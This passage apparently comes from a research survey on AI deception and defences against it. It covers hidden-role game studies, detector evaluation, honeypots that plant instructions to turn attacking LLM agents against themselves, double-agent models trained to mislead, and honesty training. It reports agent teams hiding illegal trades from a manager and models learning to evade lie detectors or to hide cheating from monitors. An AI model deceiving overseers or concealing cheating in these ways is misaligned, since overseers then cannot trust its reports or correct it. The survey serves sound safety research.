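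In a further experiment, Cui and colleagues had six models write speeches for the same 200 moments in these games, once as a villager and once as a wolf told to speak like a villager. The models used more words of certainty as wolves. This makes it less likely that the difference in the original games came only from earlier events in each game. However, the instructions changed both the model's identity and its goal, so either could be the cause.

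### Believing the right person

A target can often also get help from somebody who knows the truth. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) models this situation with Mini-Mafia, a game with one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. At night the mafioso always kills a villager, and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then talk for two rounds and vote on whom to arrest. The remaining villager doesn't know the others' roles and has to choose between two people who will probably accuse each other.

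Costa and Vicente gave each language model three scores: *m* for deceiving as the mafioso, *d* for disclosing the truth as the detective, and *v* for detecting as the villager. If *p* is the mafioso's chance of winning, their formula is

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

These are the chances it gives for a few values:

| | *v* = 0 | *v* = 1 | *v* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective more convincing (*m* − *d* = −1) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
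| Equally convincing (*m* − *d* = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mafioso more convincing (*m* − *d* = 1) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The bottom row shows that when the mafioso is the more convincing speaker, a villager with a higher detection score is more likely to vote for the wrong person. So *v* measures how strongly a villager responds to the more convincing case, which helps only if that case is usually the true one.

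The formula fits well. Costa and Vicente ran 14,000 games with 140 combinations of ten models. They estimated the scores from four fifths of the combinations and used them to predict the results of the rest. The average squared error was 76.6% lower than that from always predicting a 50% chance.

Skill at detection varied widely and did not follow general ability. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini voted for the mafioso 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a more advanced model, did so 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. In one game the detective told Claude Sonnet 4 plainly who the mafioso was, and it voted to arrest the detective. These are 2025 models, so the ranking is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, but it is a reason to test detection separately instead of assuming that a capable model will be hard to fool.

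The detective's skill mattered too. GPT-5 Mini, the best at disclosure, revealed its information in the first round of discussion in 99.8% of its games. In 69.9% of its games, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role, so the villagers had no warning from the detective to believe. Irrelevant details also affected results. Detectives did 7.1 percentage points better when they spoke last, and players called Bob did 2.2 points better than players called Diana.

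Outside the game, an auditor or a second AI system with access to the facts could play the detective's role. The user, like a villager, would then have to decide which of two fluent speakers to believe.

### An AI that can be fooled like a person

These methods all look for something odd in the deceiver's behaviour. A program could instead watch for the conditions under which people tend to be deceived. Masters, Sarkadi, Wallis and McBurney propose this in *Inside Deception*, a short paper in the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). Their program would be a "digital twin" of a fallible human observer. It would receive the same messages as the person, react to them with the same weaknesses, and warn that someone might be deceiving it.

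The proposal starts from 21 factors that help deceivers. Five mainly hide the truth, six create false beliefs, and ten push people into acting without thinking. At a workshop, researchers from fields including cybersecurity, marketing and psychology tried to turn two of the 21 factors into formulas.

One sign of deception is repetition, especially through several channels. People find a claim more believable when they have heard it before, even if it is plainly false, and the second hearing has the largest effect. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies spread false information about the landing sites through dummy landing craft, fake radio traffic and double agents, so that each source seemed to confirm the others. In the proposed model, repeats from a single source add less and less to the twin's belief, while each new source adds a full share. This is realistic, but it means eight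 accounts run by one person would fool the twin as they might fool its owner. The program therefore has to base its warning on how many similar messages have arrived and how quickly.

The other factor is urgency. The model calculates time pressure from the time a decision needs and the time available:

pressure = *J* × (time needed − time available) / time needed

Here *J* converts the result to the scale people use to rate pressure. If comparing two pensions takes an hour and the seller allows 15 minutes, the fraction is 0.75, or 7.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The same formula applies to scarcity, with the amount needed and the amount available in place of the times. The program might also measure stress directly, for instance from a watch's heart rate readings.

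So far, Masters and colleagues have produced only these formulas and lists of possible methods. They report no working twin and no test of whether its warnings help anyone.

Such a program would detect pressure, which can accompany true claims as well as false ones. Some offers do end at midnight, and public health campaigns repeat true messages through every channel they can. The paper suggests looking for evidence that contradicts the claim, such as plentiful stock at a shop that says it has one item left. That would separate some false deadlines from real ones.

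A patient deceiver could also avoid both triggers. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the manipulative assistant with a list of tactics relied mostly on making people feel good, which involves no deadline and no repeated claim. Trust and ego are among the 21 factors, but Masters and colleagues have not yet turned them into formulas. These two factors may matter most for assistants people use every day.

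### Inspecting the deceiver

Someone with access to the agent itself might not have to infer deception from its behaviour. Developers can use the D-BOS critic, for example, to see which of an observer's beliefs would benefit the agent. Sane and colleagues call such transparency a strict requirement wherever agents that influence people must be accountable.

With a single observer, an inspector could plot the critic's value against that observer's belief, but the plot becomes harder to read as observers are added. In Avalon, four players each hold a belief about the agent. If each belief is a single probability and the inspector tries 11 values for each, there are 14,641 combinations to examine for every situation in the game.

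The values also need careful interpretation. The critic learns which beliefs tend to come before high rewards, so it may assign a high value to a belief that accompanies success without causing it. Its estimates are likely to be worst for beliefs that rarely came up in training. Sane and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the critic can harm the agent's play, and the same errors would mislead an inspector. A high value also doesn't show that the agent can bring the belief about, so an inspector has to watch the agent act to find out whether it can.

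An outside auditor could use the critic only if the developer kept it and handed it over with proof that it had trained the released agent. Nobody could expect an enemy or a criminal to do that. Inspection is therefore a way for a developer or regulator to protect targets, not for targets to protect themselves.

It is also unclear what an inspector would look at in a language model. D-BOS has a separate input for each observer's belief because the game supplies the list of roles. A critic for a language model usually receives the text of the conversation, with no separate input for a belief such as "the user thinks this kettle is the best one", and some training methods use no critic. PROBE-RPO measures a listener's attitude, but its designers chose the three questions and set the reward for each answer. An inspector who read that reward in the code would learn what the designers wanted,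 but not which other beliefs the model had learned to exploit.

One substitute would be to give a language model's critic pairs of conversations that differ only in what the user believes. If the critic consistently gave a higher value to the conversation in which the user was mistaken, that would be grounds for concern. This would work only for beliefs the inspector had thought to test, so Sane and colleagues' case for transparency does not yet extend to systems that use language.

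### Few reliable examples

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that such examples are largely missing for intentional deception, the kind they link to the most serious risks.

Part of the problem is telling a strategy from a reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play once it is let into the garden. It may understand what its owner will think, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining, that points to a reflex.

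The same doubt applies to a language model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have been planning to conceal its bias, or may have just acquired a habit of writing harshly about those applicants.

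This question also applies to a red player trained with BBM. Researchers could check whether it still chops wood when nobody is watching, or after the blue players have identified it. If it stops, its behaviour at least depends on what others can learn from it. That would not settle the question, because the bonus is zero in both cases, and training could have produced the whole pattern as a set of habits.

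Costa and Vicente present Mini-Mafia as a source of labelled data for training deception detectors. Labels seem easy to get from hidden-role games because the software records each player's role. But a model that plays the mafioso has been told to deceive, and Smith and colleagues consider it unclear whether a model that acts a deceptive part intends to deceive anyone. A detector trained on these games might learn to recognise a model playing a villain, and could then miss an assistant that misleads its user while presenting itself as helpful.

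A prompt can also change what a model believes, or appears to believe. If a model gives opposite answers in two conversations, it may be lying in one of them, or the second prompt may have persuaded it, in which case both answers are honest.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, without trying to determine its intentions, but this would miss a shopping assistant that misled somebody using only true statements. They could take labels from the reasoning that models write out before answering, which Smith and colleagues consider sound for current models but perhaps not for future ones. They could also deliberately train models to deceive, but what those models believe and want is just as hard to establish. Naturally occurring cases, such as the model that reportedly tried to talk a software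 maintainer into accepting malicious code, are more convincing but rare.

Testing a detector takes many verified examples of deception. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 deceptions, researchers would have to run it on about 300 genuine ones without a miss. They would first have to make sure that the model was trying to deceive in each of the 300, by varying what it knew and whom it was talking to.

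## Can a target be built to resist deception or to deceive back?

A target that can't recognise a lie can still respond in ways that keep the liar from benefiting. Researchers have studied this in security games, in which a defender divides guards among several sites. The attacker watches long enough to learn how often the guards cover each site, then chooses one to attack. These models help schedule patrols at Los Angeles airport and for the US Coast Guard.

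The defender often doesn't know what the attacker wants. Learning programs estimate this by varying the patrols and recording which target the attacker chooses. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) showed in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that an attacker can defeat such a program by behaving as if it wanted something else.

In their example, one guard protects targets A and B. A successful attack on either costs the defender 1 point. The attacker gains 3 points for a successful attack on A, 1 for B, and nothing if the target is guarded. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A three quarters of the time. Attacking either target then earns the attacker 0.75 points on average, and the defender can draw the attack to A, the better-guarded target, by guarding it very slightly less.

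Now suppose the attacker always acts as if A were worth only 1 point. The defender concludes that the attacker values both targets equally and splits the guard's time evenly, which doubles both the attacker's gain and the defender's loss:

| | Time guarding A | Time guarding B | Target attacked | Attacker's gain | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker acts on its real preferences | 75% | 25% | A | 0.75 | 0.25 |
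| Attacker pretends to value both equally | 50% | 50% | A | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Same pretence, adjusted patrol | 50% | 49% | B | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A cautious defender who knew nothing about the attacker would also choose the even split, because it has the best worst case. Gan and colleagues prove that in security games an attacker can always do best by pushing the defender back to such a strategy, which makes the learning pointless. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that in a broader class of games, a player can always calculate which false preferences to display to get the best or nearly the best result.

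### Making the lie unprofitable

The last row of the table shows the countermeasure. The defender commits in advance to a patrol for each set of preferences it might infer, and lets the attacker know. If the attacker appears to value both targets equally, the defender guards B slightly less than A. An attacker with those preferences would attack B, so an attacker pretending to have them must attack B too. That earns the pretender 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would get by acting on its real preferences, so it has no reason to pretend. If the attacker really values both targets equally, the adjustment lowers the defender's payoff by only 0.01.

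To judge such a policy, Gan and colleagues calculate what share of the payoff against an honest attacker the defender keeps when the attacker may lie. They shift the payoffs so that none is negative, then take the lowest share across all possible attackers. In the example, adding 1 to the defender's payoffs gives 0.75 against an honest attacker who prefers A and 0.50 against one who lies, so a defender who ignores lying keeps 67%. If the two attackers in the example are the only possible ones, the adjusted policy guarantees 98%, and a smaller adjustment would bring this closer to 100%.

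For any finite list of possible attackers, their algorithm efficiently finds the policy with the highest guaranteed share. Under that policy, no attacker on the list can gain by misrepresenting its preferences. The guaranteed share may still be well below 100%, because the defender may have to give up a lot to remove the incentive to lie.

If the defender has no such list, it can randomly vary which target it guards slightly less when several seem equally attractive under the preferences it has inferred, favouring those where an attack would do the least harm. A liar then can't count on being steered to its favourite target. In simulations, this worked less well than the best policy but usually better than ignoring lies. In most random games, the defender lost little by ignoring lies. It lost much more when the list included an attacker whose gains exactly matched the defender's losses, because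 other attackers could benefit by imitating that one.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker keeps pretending. After pretending to value both targets equally, an attacker could strike A once and gain 1.5 on average. Gan and colleagues set this possibility aside because it would alert the defender, but the alert would come too late for a target that can lose only once, like the general in Rescue the General.

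These policies are also harder to find outside security games. A companion paper, *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019), proves that in general even a rough approximation of the best policy can be infeasible to compute. In one of its examples, a player who ignores the possibility of lies gets almost nothing, while one who allows for them gets half the maximum payoff. In another, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lie about wanting to cooperate leaves both players better off.

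The same principle can guide a blue player in Rescue the General who can't tell red from green. Blue can refuse to treat chopping wood as a reason to let a player near the general. Chopping wood then gains red nothing, and blue loses little by keeping green players away, since they are lumberjacks with no interest in the general.

### Honeypots

A target can also mislead the deceiver. Defenders in computer security have done this for about 30 years with honeypots, machines that look worth attacking but hold nothing of value. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), the first honeypots aimed at language-model attackers appeared in late 2024. They contained hidden instructions that led the attacking model to reveal itself or sabotage its own attack.

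Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, combined decoys with a full copy of the system under attack. Before any attack, a language model reads a web application's source code, predicts where attackers will target it, and plans fake pages, passwords and keys. While the application runs, ordinary software monitors each visitor. If a visitor opens a fake page, uses a fake password or sends a typical attack to a predicted weak point, the software redirects all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

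They tested this against Claude Opus 4.8 and against ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies used in real break-ins in 2026. Each attacker tried each task once with no defence and once with the honeypot:

| Attacker and tasks | Break-ins without the honeypot | Break-ins with the honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used to design the defence | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
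| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

Nine of ARTEX's first 40 tasks with the honeypot had no valid run, mostly because the attacker had used a forbidden web tool, but none of the recorded runs broke into the real application.

Many of ARTEX's attacks still worked, but against the copy (14 of the 40 and 12 of the 20). Across this version of the honeypot and a more elaborate one, ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it correctly called another item a decoy. The honeypot usually kept Claude Opus 4.8 out of the real application, but it did not make the model believe the planted secrets, since the model never submitted one in 80 runs.

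Roh and colleagues did not test simply blocking visitors once the software had identified them as attackers. Their results therefore show that the whole system works, but not that deceiving attackers is better than blocking them. An attacker could also return under a new identity, which the experiments did not allow.

More active deception is easier to notice. In *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026), language models imitated 16 web services while AI agents tried to hack them. The imitations kept attackers busy for 78.5 requests on average, compared with 30.7 for simple scripted honeypots, and attackers recognised the imitations 24% of the time. Telling the models to convince attackers that the service was secure raised the average to 101.9 requests, but also raised detection to 45%. Telling them to plant hidden instructions raised detection to 50% and shortened the interactions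 to 49.1 requests.

Attackers can prepare for honeypots too. In *Say Shibboleth*, an attacking program recognised 97% of a set of publicly available honeypots when its prompt listed clues to look for, and 19% without the clues.

### A defender that plays along

Honeypots mostly mislead attackers about computers. In *Playing Along*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained language models, which they called AI Double Agents, to mislead an attacker in conversation. In one scenario, the attacker wants to find out the department and team of an employee called Diana, and knows that she works in the Operations division. Both sides know the company's structure, but the defender doesn't know what the attacker already knows.

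If the defender puts Diana in another division, the attacker will catch the lie. To succeed, the defender has to find out that the attacker knows she works in Operations and then name a wrong department within it, such as Logistics. The attacker keeps a trust score, which starts at 5 and falls when answers are evasive or inconsistent. If it reaches zero, the attacker ends the conversation and the defender fails.

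Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, with two rewards. The first gave 1 point if the attacker declared success while holding a false belief and had learned nothing new that was true. The second gave 1 point if the defender correctly worked out what the attacker had known at the start. They trained on 225 scenarios and tested on 75 others. The attacker already knew something in the hard cases, which made up about two thirds of the test set.

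They also wrote prompts for three stronger attackers. One cross-examines the defender, one has hints about how defenders deceive, and one has those hints and also bluffs about what it knows. The table shows how often each defender fooled the attacker, in percent:

| Defender | All cases, ordinary attacker | Hard cases, ordinary attacker | Hard cases, cross-examiner | Hard cases, attacker with hints | Hard cases, bluffer |
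|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, instructions only | 36.0 | 13.2 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 19.8 |
| Trained to fool | 46.7 | 34.4 | 33.3 | 40.6 | 45.8 |
| Trained to model beliefs | 43.6 | 40.6 | 35.4 | 29.2 | 39.6 |
| Trained on both | 51.3 | 42.4 | 31.2 | 40.6 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, instructions only | 57.8 | 34.4 | 35.4 | 24.0 | 20.8 |

Training helped most in the hard cases, but over all cases, Gemini 3 Pro with instructions alone still did better against the ordinary attacker. A defender that refused to answer almost never fooled anyone, and one that gave wrong answers without considering what the attacker knew succeeded in 4.2% of hard cases.

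Training the defender only to model the attacker's beliefs tripled its success rate in hard cases, even though it was never rewarded for fooling anyone. The prompt already told it to mislead the attacker, so training gave it better information for a task it was already attempting. When Xiao and colleagues instead told the untrained Qwen3-14B what the attacker knew, its success rate in hard cases rose from 16.7% to 59.4%. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in finding out what the attacker knows.

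Adding the reward for fooling to the reward for modelling beliefs raised the rate only from 40.6% to 42.4%, which is within the variation between training runs. Against the stronger attackers, neither reward was consistently better. The figures for those attackers come from about 100 conversations each, so differences of less than ten points may be due to chance. The trained defenders did not always do worse against the stronger attackers. The defender trained only to fool had its best result against one of them, the bluffer.

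Running the ordinary attacker on a more capable model did not make it harder to fool. The untrained defender fooled an attacker running on GPT-5.4 in 50.7% of all cases, compared with 36.0% for the smaller model used in the main tests. The attacker's knowledge of the possible answers mattered much more. In an early version of the task without a shared company structure, Gemini 3 Pro fooled the attacker every time, because the attacker could not check whether an answer was possible. A fixed list of possibilities thus protects the attacker here, as a known set of roles protects players in a hidden-role game.

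Similar training worked better on another model, Ministral-3-14B. Its success rate in hard cases against the ordinary attacker rose from 11.5% with instructions only to 57.3% when it was trained to fool the attacker and 62.5% when it was trained to model beliefs. Even the better of the two trained versions failed in more than a third of the hard cases. A conversation counts as a failure whether the attacker gives up or learns the secret. If the main goal is to protect the secret, refusing may therefore be safer than trying to deceive. But Xiao and colleagues argue that an attacker who meets a refusal may come back with a better strategy.

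### If the person asking is innocent

Xiao and colleagues assume that everyone who talks to the defender is hostile. They treat distinguishing attackers from ordinary users as a separate problem, and suggest putting a filter in front of the defender so that the defender deceives only people the filter flags.

Such a filter would often flag the wrong people if attackers are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who ask about a colleague is an attacker, and the filter flags 90% of attackers and 1% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 people, it would flag 90 attackers and 999 innocent people, so more than nine in ten flagged people would be innocent.

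An innocent person who is refused knows they still need an answer and can ask someone else. The double agent would tell them, convincingly, that Diana works in Logistics. Its training rewards it for keeping their trust, and the better it does this, the less likely they are to notice the mistake and complain.

The defender also has little chance of correcting the filter's error. An attacker and a colleague could both know that Diana works in Operations, and training never rewarded the defender for recognising an innocent person. Researchers could add innocent users to the training and reward the defender for answering them correctly. The defender would then have to work out what a user wants as well as what the user knows.

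Honeypots have an advantage here, because ordinary visitors have little reason to use a fake password or open a hidden page. Roh and colleagues ran 117 tests with a program that browsed like an ordinary visitor, and it never ended up on the copy. But the program only followed links and did not log in, search or upload anything. A real user sent to the copy by mistake would stay there, and anything they entered would never reach the real application. Roh and colleagues recommend that operators keep a way to release such users.

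### Changing what the deceiver learns

Developers can try to make deception less likely by changing how they train the agent. For BBM, the simplest change would be to reverse the sign of the bonus. In the running example, a red player would then gain 1.10 for approaching the general and lose 1.22 for chopping wood, so it would earn more by revealing its role.

Aitchison and colleagues suggested an honesty bonus only for the blue team, and left it to future research whether the bonus would help blue players cooperate. Blue players had already learned to act honestly without one, because they need to recognise one another. Red's behaviour is what would have to change, and for red the bonus would conflict with winning. If a disguise gains red 10 points and loses it an honesty bonus of only 2, training will still favour the disguise.

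A bonus of this kind also applies only to the belief it measures, so the crewmates in Among Us could still invent evidence. Abdulhai and colleagues tested a penalty for false beliefs in dialogue, which has the same limit because somebody has to specify which beliefs to check.

Liu and colleagues suggest penalising pressure instead. Their persuader earns a reward when the listener's answers to three questions become more favourable. They propose adding a question about whether the listener feels pressured, which could count against the persuader. A message that raised all three favourable scores by 0.6 would earn a reward of 0.3, or 0.15 if it also raised the pressure score by 0.6. None of their experiments included this question.

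The penalty might add little in their simulation, where the listeners' instructions already make them resist pressure. It would also miss manipulation that feels pleasant, such as flattery, the tactic that manipulative assistants used most in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues. A persuader could also learn to apply pressure that the listener doesn't notice, since the penalty depends on what the listener reports.

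### Honesty training for groups of agents

The best-tested method of this kind teaches honesty directly. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated investment firm in which an AI agent gets a secret tip about a merger. The agent can illegally trade on the tip, and must then explain its decision to a manager, who asks whether it knew about the merger beforehand. The researchers did not prompt the agents to use the tip or hide it. They compared single agents with teams of three, in which one agent gathers information, another recommends a strategy, and the last one trades and reports.

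In 31.0% of runs, single agents traded on the tip, hid this in their report and kept up the deception under questioning. Teams did so in 62.2% of runs, mainly because they made the illegal trade more often (68.2% of runs compared with 35.4%). After the trade, single agents and teams were about equally likely to hide the reason for it (91%).

The researchers' remedy, called PACT, has two stages. They first trained each model on general examples of honesty, such as admitting an earlier lie or disclosing a harmful instruction, none of which involved trading. They then used a small honesty-trained model from the same family to teach honesty to the first model, which can be larger. The first model wrote answers to new prompts, and the small model gave its own probabilities for each next word. Training moved the first model's probabilities closer to the small model's by reducing the Kullback–Leibler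 divergence between them, the same quantity that limits what a red player can gain from a fully informed observer.

The table shows how often agents kept up the deception under questioning, as a share of all runs:

| | Single agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 62% |
| After training on honesty examples | 16% | 30% |
| After both stages of PACT | 6% | 15% |

These are averages over seven models and 20 combinations of instructions and pressure, with 100 runs each. PACT reduced deception the most, from 80% to 3%, when teams faced an existential threat but had instructions to act ethically. With instructions to be ruthless, the rate at which teams deceived the manager fell from 83% to 25%.

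The honesty examples seem to have worked mainly by preventing the illegal trade, and they made teams that still traded only slightly more honest about it. After this first stage, teams traded on the tip in 37% of runs and kept up the deception in 30%. So about four in five of the teams that made the trade still lied about it, compared with about nine in ten before training.

The second stage did not help in every case. Persistent deception was slightly higher after both stages (14%) than after the first alone (12%) when one of the smaller models worked in teams that passed information down a chain and faced a high risk of discovery. PACT had little effect on general ability. The largest drop across three standard tests was 3.2 percentage points, for one model on school mathematics.

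All of these results come from a single simulated scenario, and another language model judged which reports were deceptive. The method also requires control over the deceiver's training, which a developer has but the target of a criminal or a hostile state does not. A developer might also undo the benefit by later rewarding the same model for changing people's beliefs, as PROBE-RPO does. No published experiment appears to have tested whether the effects of honesty training last through that kind of later training.

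## Does research on counter-deception lower the risk or spread it?

Sane and colleagues called for counter-deception methods as a safeguard. But some of these methods, such as honeypots and double agents, use deception themselves, and most of the others have to be tested against a deceiver. Researchers who study defences against deception therefore often build deceptive systems, and many publish them.

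### Deception that nobody asked for

The main argument for the research is that deceptive agents will appear whether or not anybody studies them. D-BOS has no reward for deception, yet Sane and colleagues expect it to produce concealment whenever that helps the agent. The survey *AI Deception* concludes more broadly that training often rewards deception by default, because a system can get more reward by hiding its aims or abilities.

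*Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind* shows this in a simple market. A buyer's actions give a seller clues about what the buyer wants. Each side models what the other is thinking and maximises only its own reward. The buyers learned to act in ways that revealed less about their preferences, and the sellers learned to distrust those actions and reinterpret them.

Other experiments partly support this. Without any reward for deception, the green player in Rescue the General and the trading agents with a secret tip deceived others, but the red player did not. Since it is hard to predict where ordinary rewards will produce deception, developers have to look for it.

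Looking for it may require knowing how it works. Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that detecting machine deception arguably requires a model of how machines deceive. They wrote such a model as a program, in which a deceiver called Donald answers questions from an interrogator called Ivan. Donald simulates what Ivan would conclude from each possible answer and looks for one that leads to the false belief it wants. It then estimates its chance of success:

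chance of success = estimate of Ivan's trust × confidence in its own model of Ivan

Donald multiplies its estimate of Ivan's trust by its confidence in its model of Ivan. A reckless Donald lies if the result is at least 0.25, and a cautious one only if it is at least 0.75. With trust at 0.8 and confidence at 0.9, the result is 0.72, so only the reckless Donald lies. If Ivan becomes so hard to predict that Donald's confidence drops to 0.3, the result is 0.24 and neither lies. In this model, a target can deter lies by being unpredictable, even if it remains trusting. Sarkadi and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves, so the model suggests defences to test but does not show that they work on real systems.

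Studying deceivers can also give their targets accurate, current information about them. In theory, this protects the targets, but the experimental evidence is mixed. In one experiment, a list of clues made an attacking program far better at recognising honeypots. In another, general hints about defenders' tactics helped attackers against only some of the double agents. Specific, current information may protect a target much better than a general warning, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

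### Turning a defence around

Xiao and colleagues concede that others could reverse the objectives of their training method. Their reward for fooling an attacker depends on whether the listener ends the conversation satisfied and wrong, not on whether the listener is an attacker, so a fraudster could use it against a customer. The honesty penalty of Abdulhai and colleagues could be reversed just as easily to reward deception.

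Publishing only the part of such a method that seems harmless may not reduce the risk. Training a double agent only to understand its attacker's beliefs roughly tripled its success at fooling the attacker in hard cases. Rewarding it only for fooling the attacker also raised the share of conversations in which it correctly worked out what the attacker already knew, from 36% to 49%. However, the double agents had instructions to mislead. A tutor also needs to know what a student believes, so restricting this kind of training would prevent many good uses.

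The same problem affects research on people's weaknesses. The paper by Masters and colleagues is meant to warn targets, but its full title is *Inside Deception: How to Exploit a Target*. A protective program could use their formula for time pressure to decide when to step in, and a seller could use it to decide how short to make a deadline. A British fellowship scheme for intelligence research supported two of the researchers, but this support, like the defence funding for BBM, is not evidence that the work has been used.

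Xiao and colleagues, Sarkadi and colleagues, and the developers of BBM have published their code. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues that such methods follow a predictable path into real applications. Nobody appears to have traced a real case of fraud or manipulation to published research on counter-deception, but this is only weak reassurance, since fraudsters don't disclose where they got their methods.

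Xiao and colleagues reply that their training does not unlock a new ability, because language models already produce misleading information whenever they "hallucinate", or state invented facts. This reply is only partly convincing. A hallucination has no target, and in the hard cases from their own experiments, most lies told without regard to what the attacker knew failed. The training added the ability to find a lie that an informed listener would accept.

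The reply is stronger for the many targets who are much less informed. The assistants that steered people towards harmful purchases needed only an instruction to do so. Publishing a better training method therefore adds little to the danger for a trusting shopper, but it may add more for a bank employee who checks what callers say against the bank's records.

### Detectors that teach evasion

Deception detectors become risky when developers use their output to train the model they are meant to catch. The model can then earn more reward either by becoming honest or by learning to lie in ways the detector misses. Detection otherwise seems the safest kind of counter-deception research, because a detector doesn't deceive anyone.

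Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested which of these happens. They built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks the app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened.

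In the simulation, careful checking is expensive, and the cheaper raters prefer a deceptive answer when they don't notice the deception. A lie detector that reads the model's internal activity flags suspicious answers for careful checking. A lie that gets past the detector scores 2, a truthful answer scores 1, and a lie the detector catches scores −1.

If the detector caught a share *d* of all lies at random, lying would earn 2 − 3*d* points on average, which is more than the 1 point for honesty only if *d* is below a third. But some models became overwhelmingly deceptive even when the detector caught well over a third of lies, probably because it does not miss lies at random. A model that tries many answers can learn what kind of lie gets through and then tell mostly that kind.

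Under the worst conditions, models gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. Models were more honest when the detector caught nearly all lies, when training kept them close to an honest starting version, and when they learned from a fixed set of examples instead of from their own attempts. With fixed examples and realistically accurate detectors, the deception rate stayed below 25%.

These results come from one dataset and fairly small models that earlier training had made mostly honest. Cundy and Gleave don't know whether the results would hold for much larger models. Detectors tend to be more accurate on larger models, but larger models may also need fewer examples to discover what a detector misses.

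Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, uses a mathematical model to explain why a penalty can produce concealment. An agent earns 1 point for completing a task, some tasks are impossible to complete honestly, and a monitor catches open cheating more often than hidden cheating. For illustration, suppose that it catches 90% of open cheating and 20% of hidden cheating. Cheating costs the agent 0.05 points, hiding it costs another 0.10, and honest work on a solvable task costs 0.30. The agent's average payoffs are then:

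| What the agent does | No penalty | No reward if caught | No reward for any cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats openly | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Cheats and hides it | 0.85 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| Works honestly on a solvable task | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Works honestly on an impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty, the agent cheats openly on every task. If it loses the reward whenever the monitor catches it cheating, honest work becomes its best choice on solvable tasks, but it switches to hidden cheating on impossible ones. It cheats on the impossible tasks as often as before, but the monitor's flag rate there falls from 90% to 20%, which looks like progress. The monitor would have to catch more than 85% of the hidden cheating on those tasks to remove the incentive for it.

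A better remedy, shown in the last column, is to repair the task so that cheating never earns a reward. Developers can also reward the agent for reporting that a task is impossible, as long as they check some of these reports. Hochberg says that nobody has yet tested whether the model's exact conditions apply when language models are trained. The model does fit an earlier experiment that Hochberg describes, in which a language model penalised for detected cheating kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions in its written reasoning.

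*AI Deception* goes further, saying that attempts to reduce deception push models toward subtler deception, and that deception cannot be removed without damaging a model's intelligence. That is too pessimistic, given that the honesty training tested by Onyame and colleagues greatly reduced deception with little loss of general ability. Their method may have avoided the problem because it taught honesty by example instead of using a lie detector's verdicts as a reward, but nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

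### Who gets ahead in an arms race?

If deceivers and defenders both learn from the same research, it matters which side gains more. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023), by Stefan Sarkadi, simulated an evolving population of deceivers and investigators that differed in how deeply they modelled others. Investigators dominated only when they reasoned one level deeper than the deceivers did, and dominance kept changing in a cycle. Population size and whether agents learned from one another also affected which strategies won.

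In a race between deceivers and defenders, research that lets both sides reason one level deeper gives neither an advantage over the other. It helps defenders only if they learn more from it or use it sooner.

Reasoning more deeply can also hurt defenders. *Between prudence and paranoia* reports simulations of the repeated ultimatum game, the same kind of game that Alon and colleagues used to test their aleph mechanism. Deeper reasoning led to both successful deception and reasonable scepticism when the players' depths of reasoning were well matched, but players whose reasoning was too sophisticated became paranoid and lost trust and reward.

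Training against a stronger opponent doesn't always help. Xiao and colleagues trained one double agent against an attacker that bluffs about what it knows. In hard cases, this double agent fooled the bluffing attacker 34.4% of the time, the same rate as a double agent trained only against the ordinary attacker.

The simulations do not show whether attackers or defenders would benefit first in the real world. A fraudster can use a published method as soon as it works on somebody, while a defence has to reach many potential victims before it makes much difference. Nobody can fix people's tendency to believe what they have heard before within weeks, as software companies can fix a flaw in a program. But a model's developer can inspect it before release and change its training, which outsiders with access only to the finished service cannot do. Research on deception by the developer's own models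 therefore favours the defender more than research on deceiving people does.

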